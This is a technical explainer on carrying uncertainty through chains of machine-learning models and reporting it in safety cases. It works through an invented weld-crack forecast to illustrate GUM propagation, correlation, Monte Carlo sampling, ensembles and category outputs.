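# Carrying uncertainty through chains of AI steps and reporting it for safety assurance

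## What does it mean to carry uncertainty through a chain of AI steps?

Many AI systems are chains, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. For example, one model interprets sensor data, another makes a prediction from that interpretation, and a further step turns the prediction into a decision. Every step has some error, which passes to later steps along with the output. Uncertainty propagation means working out how the uncertainty at one step changes the uncertainty of later steps and of the final result. Engineers need to know the final uncertainty if they want to use a chain where people could get hurt, because they have to convince somebody else, often a regulator, that the system is acceptably safe.

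### A crack in a weld

Suppose a plant operator has found a crack in a steel weld and must decide whether the weld can stay in service for another five years. An image model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures of cracks, estimates a depth of 4.0 mm from an inspection image, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A growth model predicts that the crack will deepen by 0.30 mm a year, with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm a year. A forecast step adds five years of growth to the present depth and compares the total, 5.5 mm, with a limit of 8.0 mm. The numbers are invented, but many real systems have this structure.

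The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If the image model's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then when it reads 4.0 mm, the true depth is between 3.5 and 4.5 mm in about two thirds of cases and between 3.0 and 5.0 mm in about 95%.

The weld appears to pass, since 5.5 mm is well below 8.0 mm. The operator does not yet know how likely the crack is to reach 8.0 mm anyway, which depends on how the two standard deviations combine.

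Uncertainty enters this chain through the inputs, the models and the approximations. The inspection image, an input, may be grainy or show the crack from a poor angle. The image model may have been trained on few examples of this kind of steel, and the growth model may rest on a wrong idea of how cracks behave. The forecast step can add approximation error, which comes from replacing an exact calculation with a simpler or faster one. It multiplies one year's growth by five, and this straight-line forecast underestimates the depth if cracks grow faster as they deepen. The border between a model and an approximation is not sharp. The straight line is an approximation if engineers know the right growth curve and skip it to save time, but if nobody knows the curve, it is a model and possibly a wrong one.

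In a chain these sources also change places. The image model's uncertainty, whatever caused it, reaches the forecast step as uncertainty about an input.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives a finer list of seven sources of uncertainty for a single perception model, using pedestrian detection as its example. The list applies fairly easily to the weld. People may disagree about what counts as the depth of a branching crack. The training images may leave out some kinds of crack. Paint may hide part of this one, and the scanner has limited resolution. The people who labelled the training images made mistakes. The model may have learned something other than what its developers intended. The plant may differ from the places where the training images were taken. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between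 the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The paper is a position paper and includes no measurements of these effects, but its list shows how much a model's own uncertainty figure can miss. If every labeller measured cracks slightly too shallow, the model would learn to do the same, and nothing in its output would reveal the error.

### The basic terms

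The standard reference on uncertainty is the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM, 2023) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. It describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. Uncertainty differs from error. If the crack is exactly 4.0 mm deep, the reading has no error, but the operator cannot know that and the uncertainty is still 0.5 mm.

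One can express uncertainty as a standard deviation, as an interval with a stated probability of containing the true value, or as a probability distribution. The distribution is the most complete, since the other two can be calculated from it. JCGM also counts essentially computational processes as measurement, so a neural network that estimates a depth could qualify. A forecast of a depth five years away is less clearly a measurement, though much of the same mathematics applies.

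**Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from noise or real variability, and more training data would not remove it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use the example of a partly hidden handwritten number that could be 41 or 11. However many such pictures a model trains on, both answers stay plausible. (A different kind of data can help where more of the same cannot: a picture with nothing in the way would settle it.)

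**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge, such as too little training data or the wrong model. The textbook's example is a self-driving car that learned mostly from daytime videos and then has to drive at night. Training on night-time videos would reduce this uncertainty.

For the weld, the distinction affects what the operator should spend money on. A better scanner helps against a grainy image, and more labelled examples help against an unfamiliar steel. It is hard to tell how much of a model's uncertainty is of each kind, and Mucsányi and colleagues call this an open research topic. For most of their book, they also assume that some version of the chosen model can match reality, and they note that most existing methods do the same. This assumption matters for safety because, if real cracks grow in a way that the growth model cannot represent, its estimated epistemic uncertainty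 may be far too small.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated crack detector gives each of 1,000 findings a 90% probability of being right, about 900 of them should be right. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, and a calibrated detector can still be useless. If one weld in ten is cracked, a detector that gives every weld a 10% chance of being cracked is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish cracked welds from sound ones.

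**Coverage** is how often a reported interval or set contains the true value. Suppose the image model gives a depth interval for each of 200 cracks, and technicians then cut the welds open and measure the cracks. If 180 of the intervals contain the measured depth, coverage is 90%, even if the model's documentation states a different figure.

**Dependence** between two steps means that knowing the error in one gives some information about the error in the other. If the growth model takes the depth reading as an input, a reading that is too deep may also raise the predicted growth, and both errors then move the forecast in the same direction. JCGM warns that leaving out dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions when someone compares a result with a specification, as the forecast step does with its 8.0 mm limit.

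### Estimating, calibrating, propagating, communicating

People use "handling uncertainty" for several activities that need different skills and fail in different ways. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built around large language models, separates four of them. The table applies this division to the weld.

| Activity | In the crack example | One way it fails |
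|---|---|---|
| Estimating | The image model attaches 0.5 mm to its depth reading | The steel is unfamiliar and the figure is too small |
| Calibrating | Engineers compare past readings with cracks they have cut open; if the errors spread by 0.7 mm, they enlarge the figure | The cracks in the comparison differ from those in the plant |
| Propagating | The forecast step works out the uncertainty of the depth in five years from that of the depth now and of the growth rate | The step passes on 5.5 mm and drops the rest |
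| Communicating | The operator's screen shows the chance that the crack will pass 8.0 mm within five years | The operator takes it for a chance per year |

A team can do three of these well and still mislead the operator through the fourth.

Xia and colleagues use "propagation" more broadly than measurement scientists do. In the GUM, propagation passes the uncertainties of the inputs through a measurement model, which is a formula or algorithm that relates the inputs to the output. Xia and colleagues count any transfer of an uncertainty signal across a boundary where its scope, form, user or purpose changes as propagation. The broader sense is useful for language-model systems, where often nobody can write down a formula for how one step's uncertainty affects the next.

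One example is an office assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether to approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The assistant's search finds rules about employees but little about contractors. While the language model drafts an answer, it produces an internal signal of how reliable the draft is. The surrounding software uses this signal to decide whether to answer, decline or escalate. If support for the answer stays weak, the employee sees a warning that the policy material on contractors looks incomplete and that a person should review the case. Repeated cases may end up in a governance record showing that questions about contractors often need escalation.

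What is uncertain changes along the chain. At first it is whether one draft is sound, then whether the employee has enough information to go ahead, and finally, in the governance record, whether the assistant suits this type of question at all. A number that is good enough for the first purpose can be inadequate for the last. Xia and colleagues argue that when a figure serves as evidence for assurance, its numerical calibration matters less than what it applies to, how far it extends and whether others can trace where it came from. An assessor who receives "0.5 mm" for the weld would have to ask which steels and depths it holds for, and which version of the image model the engineers tested.

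### Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The practice has since spread to many industries.

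The organisation responsible for a hazard is also responsible for its safety case. *Safety cases* (2026), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), makes the "dutyholder" the owner of the case. At a nuclear plant this is normally the company that holds the site licence. Contractors may do some of the work, but the dutyholder must be able to understand and act on what they produce, and it keeps legal responsibility. The dutyholder is also meant to be the main user of the case, which sets the limits within which staff run the plant.

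An assessor is a person or body, such as a regulator, that judges the case independently of those who built the system. ONR's inspectors do this for nuclear sites. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure published in its online system, ASEMS, the case brings together safety information from the ministry and its contractors. Independent specialists and outside regulators review it where necessary.

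The assessor of the weld has to judge a claim such as "the crack will stay below 8.0 mm for the next five years." The image model's uncertainty is not enough to settle this. A standard deviation of 0.5 mm may be small enough for a shallow crack but too large for one already close to the limit, and even an excellent image model does not make up for a poor growth model. Czarnecki and Salay make the same point about driving. A perception error is tolerable for a slightly rough road surface but not for a large pothole, so engineers have to derive the performance they require of perception from the risk of a crash.

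Margins are another reason to look at the end of the chain. ONR expects a safety case to allow for uncertainty without piling up excessive pessimism. If the people responsible for the image model, the growth model and the forecast each add their own margin, nobody can say how cautious the result is. Similarly, the defence procedure requires that where subsystems have separate safety cases, the project should integrate or reconcile them with the system's safety case, so that the system's case deals properly with interfaces and assumptions.

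When outcomes are known quickly and mistakes have minor consequences, an assessor can ignore the separate steps, test the whole chain and count its wrong decisions. For the weld, this would mean following a large number of cracks for five years, by which time the operator would probably have replaced both models. The assessor therefore has to use evidence about the separate steps in place of much of the evidence about the whole chain, and only propagation connects the two.

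### Three meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" appears all over the documents that an assessor reads, in at least three senses.

*Stated confidence* is the probability a model gives that its own output is correct. For example, a crack detector might mark a weld as cracked with a stated confidence of 0.95. This number applies to that one weld, and whether it can be read as a probability depends on how well the detector is calibrated.

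In statistics, a *confidence level* is how often a procedure for computing a bound gives a bound that holds. Suppose testers run the detector on 300 welds that they know to be cracked, and it misses none. They can then report, at a 95% confidence level, that it misses fewer than 1% of cracks. If it missed 1% or more, it would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time, provided that the 300 welds are independent of one another and typical of the welds in use. The 95% describes the testers' method, so if they had chosen 90%, the same test of the same detector would have supported a bound of about 0.8%.

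Measurement science adds to the confusion over terms. A coverage interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the information available. JCGM's vocabulary of metrology advises against calling it a "confidence interval", because statisticians use that term for something else. Yet the GUM calls the stated probability the "level of confidence", according to *2.37 coverage probability* in the same vocabulary. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions in its glossary that the level of confidence is known only to the extent that the assumptions about the shape of the distribution are justified.

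*Assurance confidence* is how strongly the evidence and reasoning in a safety case justify believing its claim. An assessor may accept the arithmetic of the 300-weld test and still doubt the case, because all the welds came from one plant or because nobody considered corrosion. Such doubts lower assurance confidence without changing the detector's 0.95 or the testers' 95%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) traces them to the evidence, the chain of reasoning, the choice of claim, and whether the argument will remain valid over time.

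The paper also borrows a four-level scale of uncertainty, which shows where numbers are no longer enough. For the weld, the lowest level is the spread of the depth readings, 0.5 mm. The second is how precisely the available tests determine that 0.5 mm, which a statistician can express as an interval. The third is whether the evidence is complete, for instance whether the test cracks included the kinds that occur in this plant. The top level is whether anybody understands how the crack grows well enough for a probability to mean much, and at that level the assessor has to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

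## How is uncertainty calculated through a single trained model?

The weld operator has a forecast of 5.5 mm and two standard deviations, but not yet the uncertainty of the forecast itself. The usual method for calculating it comes from the part of the GUM on combining uncertainties, which JCGM (2008) wrote with laboratory measurements in mind. JCGM's 2023 introduction to the GUM still refers readers to that part.

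One can apply this method to a trained model by treating the model as a long formula with fixed parameters. The method then gives the uncertainty in the output that comes from uncertainty in the inputs. It doesn't cover the chance that training produced a poor formula, which needs separate treatment.

### The first-order formula

Suppose an output y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on through a function f. Each input has a standard deviation u(xᵢ), which JCGM calls its standard uncertainty. If one input changes slightly, the output changes by some multiple of that amount. The multiple is the sensitivity coefficient cᵢ, or in mathematical terms the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ. The standard uncertainty of the output follows from

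u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand sum runs over all the inputs, and the right-hand sum runs over every pair of different inputs. The correlation coefficient r lies between −1 and +1 and measures how closely the errors in two inputs move together. If the errors are independent, r is zero and so is the right-hand sum. The product u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance of the two inputs, so the right-hand sum is called the "covariance term".

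The formula is first-order because it replaces f with its tangent line (or tangent plane, for several inputs) at the measured values. If f is itself a straight line or plane, this replacement introduces no error.

JCGM illustrates the effect of the covariance term with ten resistors wired in series, each calibrated against the same reference resistor, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 Ω. Without the covariance term, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.32 Ω for the whole row. The correct value is 1 Ω, because an error in the reference shifts all ten calibrations in the same direction. JCGM lists a shared instrument, a shared standard and a shared reference dataset as causes of such correlation. The errors of two models trained on the same labelled images are correlated in much the same way.

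The standard uncertainties don't have to come from repeated measurements. If a scanner's maker promises only that its error stays within ±1 mm, JCGM advises treating every error in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1/√3 mm, or about 0.58 mm.

### The weld in numbers

The forecast is the present depth plus five times the yearly growth, so the sensitivity coefficients are 1 and 5. If the two errors are independent,

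u² = (1 × 0.5)² + (5 × 0.10)² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50

and the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.71 mm. The limit of 8.0 mm is 2.5 mm above the forecast, or about 3.54 standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding it is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Depth and growth contribute equally here, so even a perfect scanner would only bring the standard deviation down to 0.5 mm. (Engineers list such contributions in an uncertainty budget.)

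Now suppose that the growth model takes the depth reading as an input and predicts an extra 0.16 mm a year for every extra millimetre of depth. A depth error of 0.5 mm then causes a growth error of 0.08 mm a year. If the growth model also has an independent error of 0.06 mm a year, its total error is still 0.10 mm a year, because 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.10². But the correlation between the depth and growth errors is now 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. The covariance term adds 2 × 1 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.40, which raises u² to 0.90 and the standard deviation to 0.95 mm. The chance of exceeding the limit rises about twentyfold, to about 0.004, although neither model's own uncertainty has changed.

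JCGM also describes how to avoid the covariance term by treating the shared cause as a separate input. In the weld example, the depth error affects the forecast both directly and through the growth model, so its full sensitivity coefficient is 1 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.8. The remaining growth error is independent of the depth error. The sum is (1.8 × 0.5)² + (5 × 0.06)² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, as before. This version is easier to defend to an assessor because it shows where the 0.8 comes from.

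Finally, suppose the straight-line forecast has an approximation error of 0.3 mm compared with a more exact growth curve. If the engineers know that the forecast is 0.3 mm too shallow for this weld, they should correct it to 5.8 mm. JCGM advises against leaving a known error in place and enlarging the uncertainty to make up for it. If they know only the typical size of the error and not its direction, they can add it as a third independent term with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm.

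| Assumption | Forecast (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Chance of exceeding 8.0 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.0002 |
| Independent, with 0.3 mm of unknown direction | 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.0006 |
| Independent, corrected by 0.3 mm | 5.8 | 0.71 | 0.0009 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| Correlation of 0.8, with 0.3 mm of unknown direction | 5.5 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
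| Correlation of 0.8, corrected by 0.3 mm | 5.8 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

The chances in the last column are much less certain than the standard deviations. According to JCGM, a standard deviation calculated from ten observations has a relative uncertainty of about 24%. If the engineers got their 0.5 mm from ten cracks and the right figure is 0.62 mm, the true chance is four times the one in the top row. The assumption of a normal distribution matters even more. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. If the forecast error followed it, with the same standard deviation of 0.71 mm, the chance would be about 0.003 instead of 0.0002. With only ten or twenty test cracks, the engineers could hardly tell which distribution the errors follow.

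### Monte Carlo

The first-order formula gives a standard deviation and leaves the shape of the distribution to be assumed. In a supplement to the GUM, JCGM (2008) describes a method that calculates the shape as well. It uses random sampling, which is why it carries the name Monte Carlo:

1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. Draw M sets of input values at random from the distributions of the inputs. If some inputs depend on each other, draw them together from a joint distribution.
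3. Run the model on each set, which gives M outputs.
4. Sort the outputs from smallest to largest.
5. Take their average as the estimate and their standard deviation as its standard uncertainty.
6. Read a coverage interval off the sorted list. One choice for a 95% interval is to cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The model can be anything that turns inputs into an output, and no derivatives are needed. A million trials are often enough to give the length of a 95% interval to one or two significant digits, and for a simple model they take a few seconds on a personal computer.

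Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more trials. In a million trials of the weld with independent errors, about 200 forecasts would exceed 8.0 mm, give or take 14. In ten thousand trials, about two would, and possibly none. JCGM recommends at least 10,000 times 1/(1 − p) trials for a coverage probability p, which is 200,000 for a 95% interval and about 50 million for estimating a probability of 0.0002.

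A large image model may be far too slow for a full Monte Carlo run. For slow models, JCGM's fallback is to run 50 or 100 trials, calculate the average and standard deviation, and assume a normal distribution. This still accounts for the model's curvature, but any small tail probability then depends entirely on the assumed shape. Running more trials also doesn't correct wrong assumptions about the inputs. If the engineers sample depth and growth independently when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, fifty million trials will give a very precise but wrong answer of 0.0002.

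### When linearising a network fails

Replacing a network with a straight line works well if the network is nearly linear over the range where the true input probably lies. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network consists of linear pieces joined at bends. The first-order formula is exact within one piece, so it can be wrong only if the range of likely inputs crosses a bend.

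If the input to a single ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output's true standard deviation is 0.58. The formula gives 0 if it uses the slope just left of zero, which is 0, and 1 if it uses the slope just right of zero, which is 1. The estimate of the output itself is also wrong, because passing the mean input through the ReLU gives 0, while the mean output is 0.40.

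The GUM handles curved functions by adding terms with higher derivatives. These terms don't help with a ReLU network, because its higher derivatives are all zero wherever they exist, so an engineer who checks them for signs of trouble will find none. JCGM's conditions for using the formula exclude this case, since they require f to have continuous derivatives near the estimate. A numerical shortcut in the GUM works better. It runs the model with the input raised and then lowered by one standard uncertainty, and takes half the difference between the outputs. This needs two runs per input and gives 0.5 for the single ReLU, which is fairly close to the true value.

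The formula is impractical for images. Errors in neighbouring pixels usually have a common cause, such as blur, glare or the angle of the scanner, so the formula would need the correlation between every pair of pixels. An image of a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs. It is easier to use the Monte Carlo method with blur and glare as the inputs. Engineers can generate many versions of the inspection image with plausible amounts of each, run the network on all of them, and measure the spread of the readings.

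### Exact results for some fixed models

For some simpler models, we can calculate the mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the output exactly, without linearising or sampling. Thompson (2024) gives the expressions in *Analytical results for uncertainty propagation through trained machine learning regression models*. Thompson works at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute.

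The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If β is the list of weights, μ the list of average inputs and Γ the table of the inputs' variances and covariances, the output has mean βᵀμ and variance βᵀΓβ. These formulas hold for any input distribution that has a mean and a variance. If the inputs are jointly normal, so is the output. The weld forecast is linear, with weights 1 and 5, so linearising added no error to the calculations above.

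Thompson's new results concern kernel models, a family that includes Gaussian processes and support vector machines. A kernel model scores how similar a new input is to each training example, then adds up the scores using fixed weights. Calculating the mean of the output therefore requires only the average of each score, and calculating the variance also requires the average product of each pair of scores. These averages have exact formulas for certain similarity functions and input distributions.

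An exact formula is easier for someone else to check than a Monte Carlo run, because they can repeat the calculation from the formula and the description of the inputs, whereas repeating the run exactly may require storing every sample. Thompson also finds that sampling takes more computation than the formula once the required accuracy is high enough. But except for linear models with normal inputs, the exact formulas give only the mean and variance, so a coverage interval still requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. The formulas also don't extend to ordinary neural networks.

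Thompson also points out that if the quantity of interest is defined as the fixed model's output, the only uncertainty is that from the inputs. That definition is consistent for some laboratory purposes, but the plant operator wants to know about the crack itself rather than the model's output.

### Passing means, variances and intervals layer by layer

A neural network alternates between linear steps and simple nonlinear functions, so one can try to calculate uncertainty exactly one step at a time when doing so for the whole network at once is too hard. For each layer, the means and variances of the inputs are used to calculate those of the outputs. The formula above is exact for the linear step. A ReLU with a normally distributed input also has an exact formula, which gives the 0.40 and 0.58 in the earlier example.

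The output of a ReLU is no longer normal. In the example, half of the probability is at exactly zero. The next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is often close enough to normal that people treat it as normal. This approximation adds a small error at every layer.

Ignoring covariances is a bigger problem. A layer with 1,000 units has about half a million variances and covariances. Keeping only the 1,000 variances simplifies the calculation, but it is the same mistake as in the ten-resistor example and can make the final uncertainty too large or too small. Suppose two units carry the same quantity, with a standard deviation of 1. If the next unit adds them, the correct standard deviation is 2, and if it subtracts them, it is 0. Without the covariance, the calculation gives 1.41 in both cases.

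Another method passes guaranteed intervals through the model. Each unit gets a lower and an upper bound, and the next layer's bounds come from the worst-case combination of these. If the inputs lie within their bounds, so does the output, whatever the distributions and correlations. For the weld, three standard deviations either side give a depth between 2.5 and 5.5 mm and a growth between 0 and 0.6 mm a year. The forecast then lies between 2.5 and 8.5 mm, which extends past the limit, so this method cannot clear the weld, although the chance of exceeding the limit is only 0.0002 if the errors are independent. The guarantee also depends on the inputs staying within their bounds, and a normally distributed input can fall outside any finite bounds.

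Over many layers the intervals become loose, because the bounds on each unit don't include how the units vary together. If two units always carry the same number, between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives −2 to 2. The excess width accumulates across layers. For example, a layer might treat two numbers as a point on a plane and rotate the plane by 45 degrees. A square of possible points becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright square that contains the diamond is 1.41 times as wide as the original. Eight such layers return every point to where it started, but the calculated square is now 16 times as wide as the real one. Tighter methods track some relations between units but take more computing time.

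### Adding the model's own uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the parameters are fixed and correct. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out that the GUM can in principle treat uncertain parameters as additional inputs with their own uncertainties and covariances. A network with millions of parameters has too many covariances for that, so in practice people compare whole networks instead.

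An **ensemble** is a set of networks that engineers train for the same task, for example from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If the networks disagree about an input, the training data did not settle the answer. Suppose that five networks read the crack as 3.55, 3.85, 4.00, 4.15 and 4.45 mm deep, and that each also puts the noise in its reading at 0.4 mm. The law of total variance combines the two kinds of spread. With θ for the parameters, it states

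Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The total variance is the average of the networks' predicted variances plus the variance of their estimates. Here that is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, which gives the standard deviation of 0.5 mm used from the start. People often interpret the 0.16 as aleatoric uncertainty and the 0.09 as epistemic uncertainty.

**Bayesian methods** start with a prior probability distribution over the model's parameters and use the training data to update it to a posterior. The prediction is an average over all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. For large networks, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from it, which is slow, and variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, switches off random units in each run and uses the spread of the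 outputs to estimate uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues note that it works for very complex networks but does not model each source of uncertainty separately.

Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal errors they share, such as those caused by labels that all understate crack depth. These errors also matter when one model reads many welds. If the model underestimates the depth of one kind of crack by 0.3 mm, it does so on every weld in the plant with that kind of crack, so the operator can't count on the errors averaging out.

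The uncertainty a model reports may not cover every source. A Gaussian process, for instance, gives a variance with each prediction, but Thompson (2025) explains that this variance covers uncertainty about the model, not about the new input. In *Analytical results for combined data and model uncertainty for machine learning regression*, Thompson gives exact expressions that combine the two for Gaussian processes and linear regression. For most other models, combining them requires sampling.

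### Nested Monte Carlo

In *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025) calculate the uncertainty of a trained model that always gives the same output for the same input. They calibrate the model as a laboratory would calibrate an instrument, choosing a series of reference values for the output and running the model on 30 different sets of inputs for each one. The gap between the average prediction and the reference value shows the bias, which they correct. The spread of the 30 predictions gives the model's uncertainty at that value.

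The first test used an electrical circuit for which an exact formula exists. A network trained on 5,000 simulated examples gave a resistance incompatible with the formula, while a network trained on 490,000 examples gave a compatible one. The next test used a network that estimates the output of a gas and steam power plant from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and condenser vacuum. The model contributed an uncertainty of 0.14% and the input sensors 0.77%, so the model's contribution was considered negligible.

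In the follow-up paper, *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) deal with cases where the model's own uncertainty is too large to ignore. They put one Monte Carlo calculation inside another. The outer loop draws M sets of inputs and runs the network on each. For each of the M outputs, the inner loop looks up the model's uncertainty at that value in the calibration results and draws Q possible values around the output. The M × Q values form the distribution of the result. They also computed the total uncertainty more simply, by adding the variance due to the inputs and the variance due to the model.

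| | Power plant | Battery charge |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 451.0 MW | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty from inputs | 1.5 MW | 1.4% |
| Uncertainty from model | 0.6 MW | 0.3% |
| Combined | 1.7 MW | 1.5% |
| 95% interval, inputs only | 448.3 to 453.4 MW | 83.5 to 88.1% |
| 95% interval, variances added, normal shape | 447.8 to 454.4 MW | 83.0 to 88.6% |
| 95% interval, nested Monte Carlo | 448.0 to 454.1 MW | 83.5 to 88.4% |

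Anyone who combines the printed figures by hand gets 1.6 MW and 1.4%, so the published totals must come from unrounded values. The computation took less than a second for the power plant and five to ten minutes for the battery. The nested method and the sum of variances agree on the standard deviation, and nesting adds the shape. (For the overall distribution, a single inner draw per outer trial would do, provided there are enough trials.)

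The power plant is the same as in the 2025 paper, and the model's uncertainty of 0.6 MW, or 0.13% of the output, is nearly the same too. It was negligible beside the 0.77% from the sensors, but not beside the 0.33% in the later example, which assumed different sensors. Whether a model's own uncertainty can be ignored therefore depends on the sensors, and it can become significant when they are upgraded.

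The 0.6 MW may be too low, however, because the network's typical error on the validation data was 4.7 MW, almost eight times as much. In the 2025 paper, Angrisani and colleagues define the model's uncertainty as the dispersion of the *mean* of the 30 predictions, which is smaller than the spread of single predictions by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. If the 0.6 MW is defined the same way, single predictions spread by about 3.3 MW and the combined uncertainty is nearer 3.6 MW than 1.7 MW. But 3.6 MW may be too high, because the researchers added 5% random noise to all the inputs. For air pressure this is about 50 mbar, more than the whole range in the data, so part of the spread comes from noise that real sensors would not have. Counting how often the true output falls inside the 95% interval would help show whether the uncertainty is too low or too high. The 2026 paper compares the intervals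 by width and shape but does not report this count.

### When the output is a category

A model that labels a crack as "fatigue" or "corrosion" outputs a category, which can't have a standard deviation. The GUM covers quantities and doesn't address categories, except in pass-or-fail decisions against a tolerance. Bilson and colleagues propose using the full list of class probabilities to express a label's uncertainty, as a probability distribution does for a quantity.

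The paper compares seven ways of condensing the list of class probabilities into a single number from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely). These measures can disagree considerably. For example, suppose two outputs each cover six classes and give the leading class a probability of 0.5. In the first, the other five classes share the rest equally, while in the second, one of them has 0.46. A measure that uses only the leading probability gives 0.60 for both outputs, but entropy, which uses the whole list, gives 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Because the list cannot be recovered from such a number when there are more than two classes, Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the list itself.

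If a later calculation depends on the class, the law of total variance applies again. Suppose that a classifier gives the crack an 80% chance of being a fatigue crack, which grows by an average of 0.26 mm a year, and a 20% chance of being a corrosion crack, which grows by an average of 0.46 mm a year. The standard deviation is 0.06 mm a year in either case. The overall average growth is 0.30 mm a year. The variance is 0.06² = 0.0036 within the classes plus 0.0064 between them, which adds up to 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.10 mm a year. This mean and standard deviation are the same as in the original example, but the distribution is now a mixture of two bell curves. With independent errors, the chance of exceeding 8.0 mm is 0.00036 instead of 0.0002. If the classifier passes on only its most likely label, "fatigue", the forecast step calculates a chance of about 0.000002, which is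 nearly 200 times too low.

Bilson and colleagues tested the framework on satellite images of part of Scotland. A Bayesian classifier assigned each pixel to forest, cropland, grassland or settlements. To represent haze, they generated 25 versions of the measurements for each of 189,142 pixels. They trained the classifier on images taken in June 2020. It misclassified 1.2% of other pixels from the same date and 5.7% of pixels from June 2021.

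The classifier became less certain on the new images, but its probabilities still implied fewer than half of the errors it made. The implied error rate, which can be calculated from the average of one of the seven measures, was 0.6% in 2020 and 2.3% in 2021. The method underestimated the errors even though it explicitly models four of the five sources of uncertainty that the paper lists, all but the choice of model. The authors caution that methods of this kind typically assume no distribution shift.

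### Can the aleatoric and epistemic parts be separated?

The law of total variance gives an exact split of an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts, but the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may not fit them. Angrisani and colleagues call the distinction "often ambiguous". Following a 2021 paper by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, they say that it depends on the model, the input features and the data, and that changing any of these can move uncertainty from one category to the other.

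Their own experiments support this. In the circuit test, they kept the simulated voltage noise at 1 mV and enlarged the training set. The larger set, together with a newly tuned network, cut the mean squared error by about 96%, from 6,999 to 304 Ω². The uncertainty from the calibration also fell, even though the 2026 paper describes it as reflecting the aleatoric contribution, which more data should not reduce. Nobody could have told from the spread of the first network's predictions alone that most of it was removable.

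In the power plant test, the 2025 paper treats sensor noise as aleatoric and then reduces it by simulating better sensors, which lowered the mean squared error from 31.1 to 21.8 MW². This is consistent with the definition, since more data from the old sensors would not have achieved the same reduction, but it shows that the aleatoric part is fixed only for a given set of instruments. Bilson and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, arguing that how far the inputs can determine the class depends on which inputs the developers chose.

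Using the wrong type of model causes a more dangerous confusion. Suppose that real cracks grow along a curve and engineers train an ensemble of straight-line models. The lines miss the data, and the models can only treat the misses as noise. As the engineers add data, the lines converge and the epistemic part shrinks towards zero. The ensemble then classifies nearly all the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, even though a curved model would remove much of it. According to Angrisani and colleagues, people usually leave this kind of error out and consider it unfeasible to quantify.

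The total uncertainty is therefore easier to defend than its split into epistemic and aleatoric parts, because engineers can check the total against known outcomes. They can partly test the split by retraining the ensemble on half the data, which should increase the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part roughly unchanged. If the "aleatoric" part changes too, some of it was epistemic. This test would not detect the problem with the straight lines, though, so engineers also need to try a different type of model.

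## How is uncertainty passed from one module to the next?

In the weld chain, the image model outputs a depth and a standard deviation. The growth model and the forecast step can use the standard deviation only if they are built to accept it. If the interface between two modules passes only the depth, later modules receive no information about its uncertainty, however carefully engineers calculated it.

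According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, the uncertainty of a detected object should feed into the tracking of that object, then into the prediction of its movement, and then into the planner's safety margins. If each module discards its uncertainty instead, overconfidence builds up along the chain and the planner receives estimates with no indication of how reliable they are. Modules can pass on only the uncertainty that somebody has estimated, so no data format between them would fix an error that nobody has accounted for. In the survey's example, if a camera has shifted by 1° relative to the laser scanner and nobody has noticed, an object 100 m away appears 1.75 m to one side.

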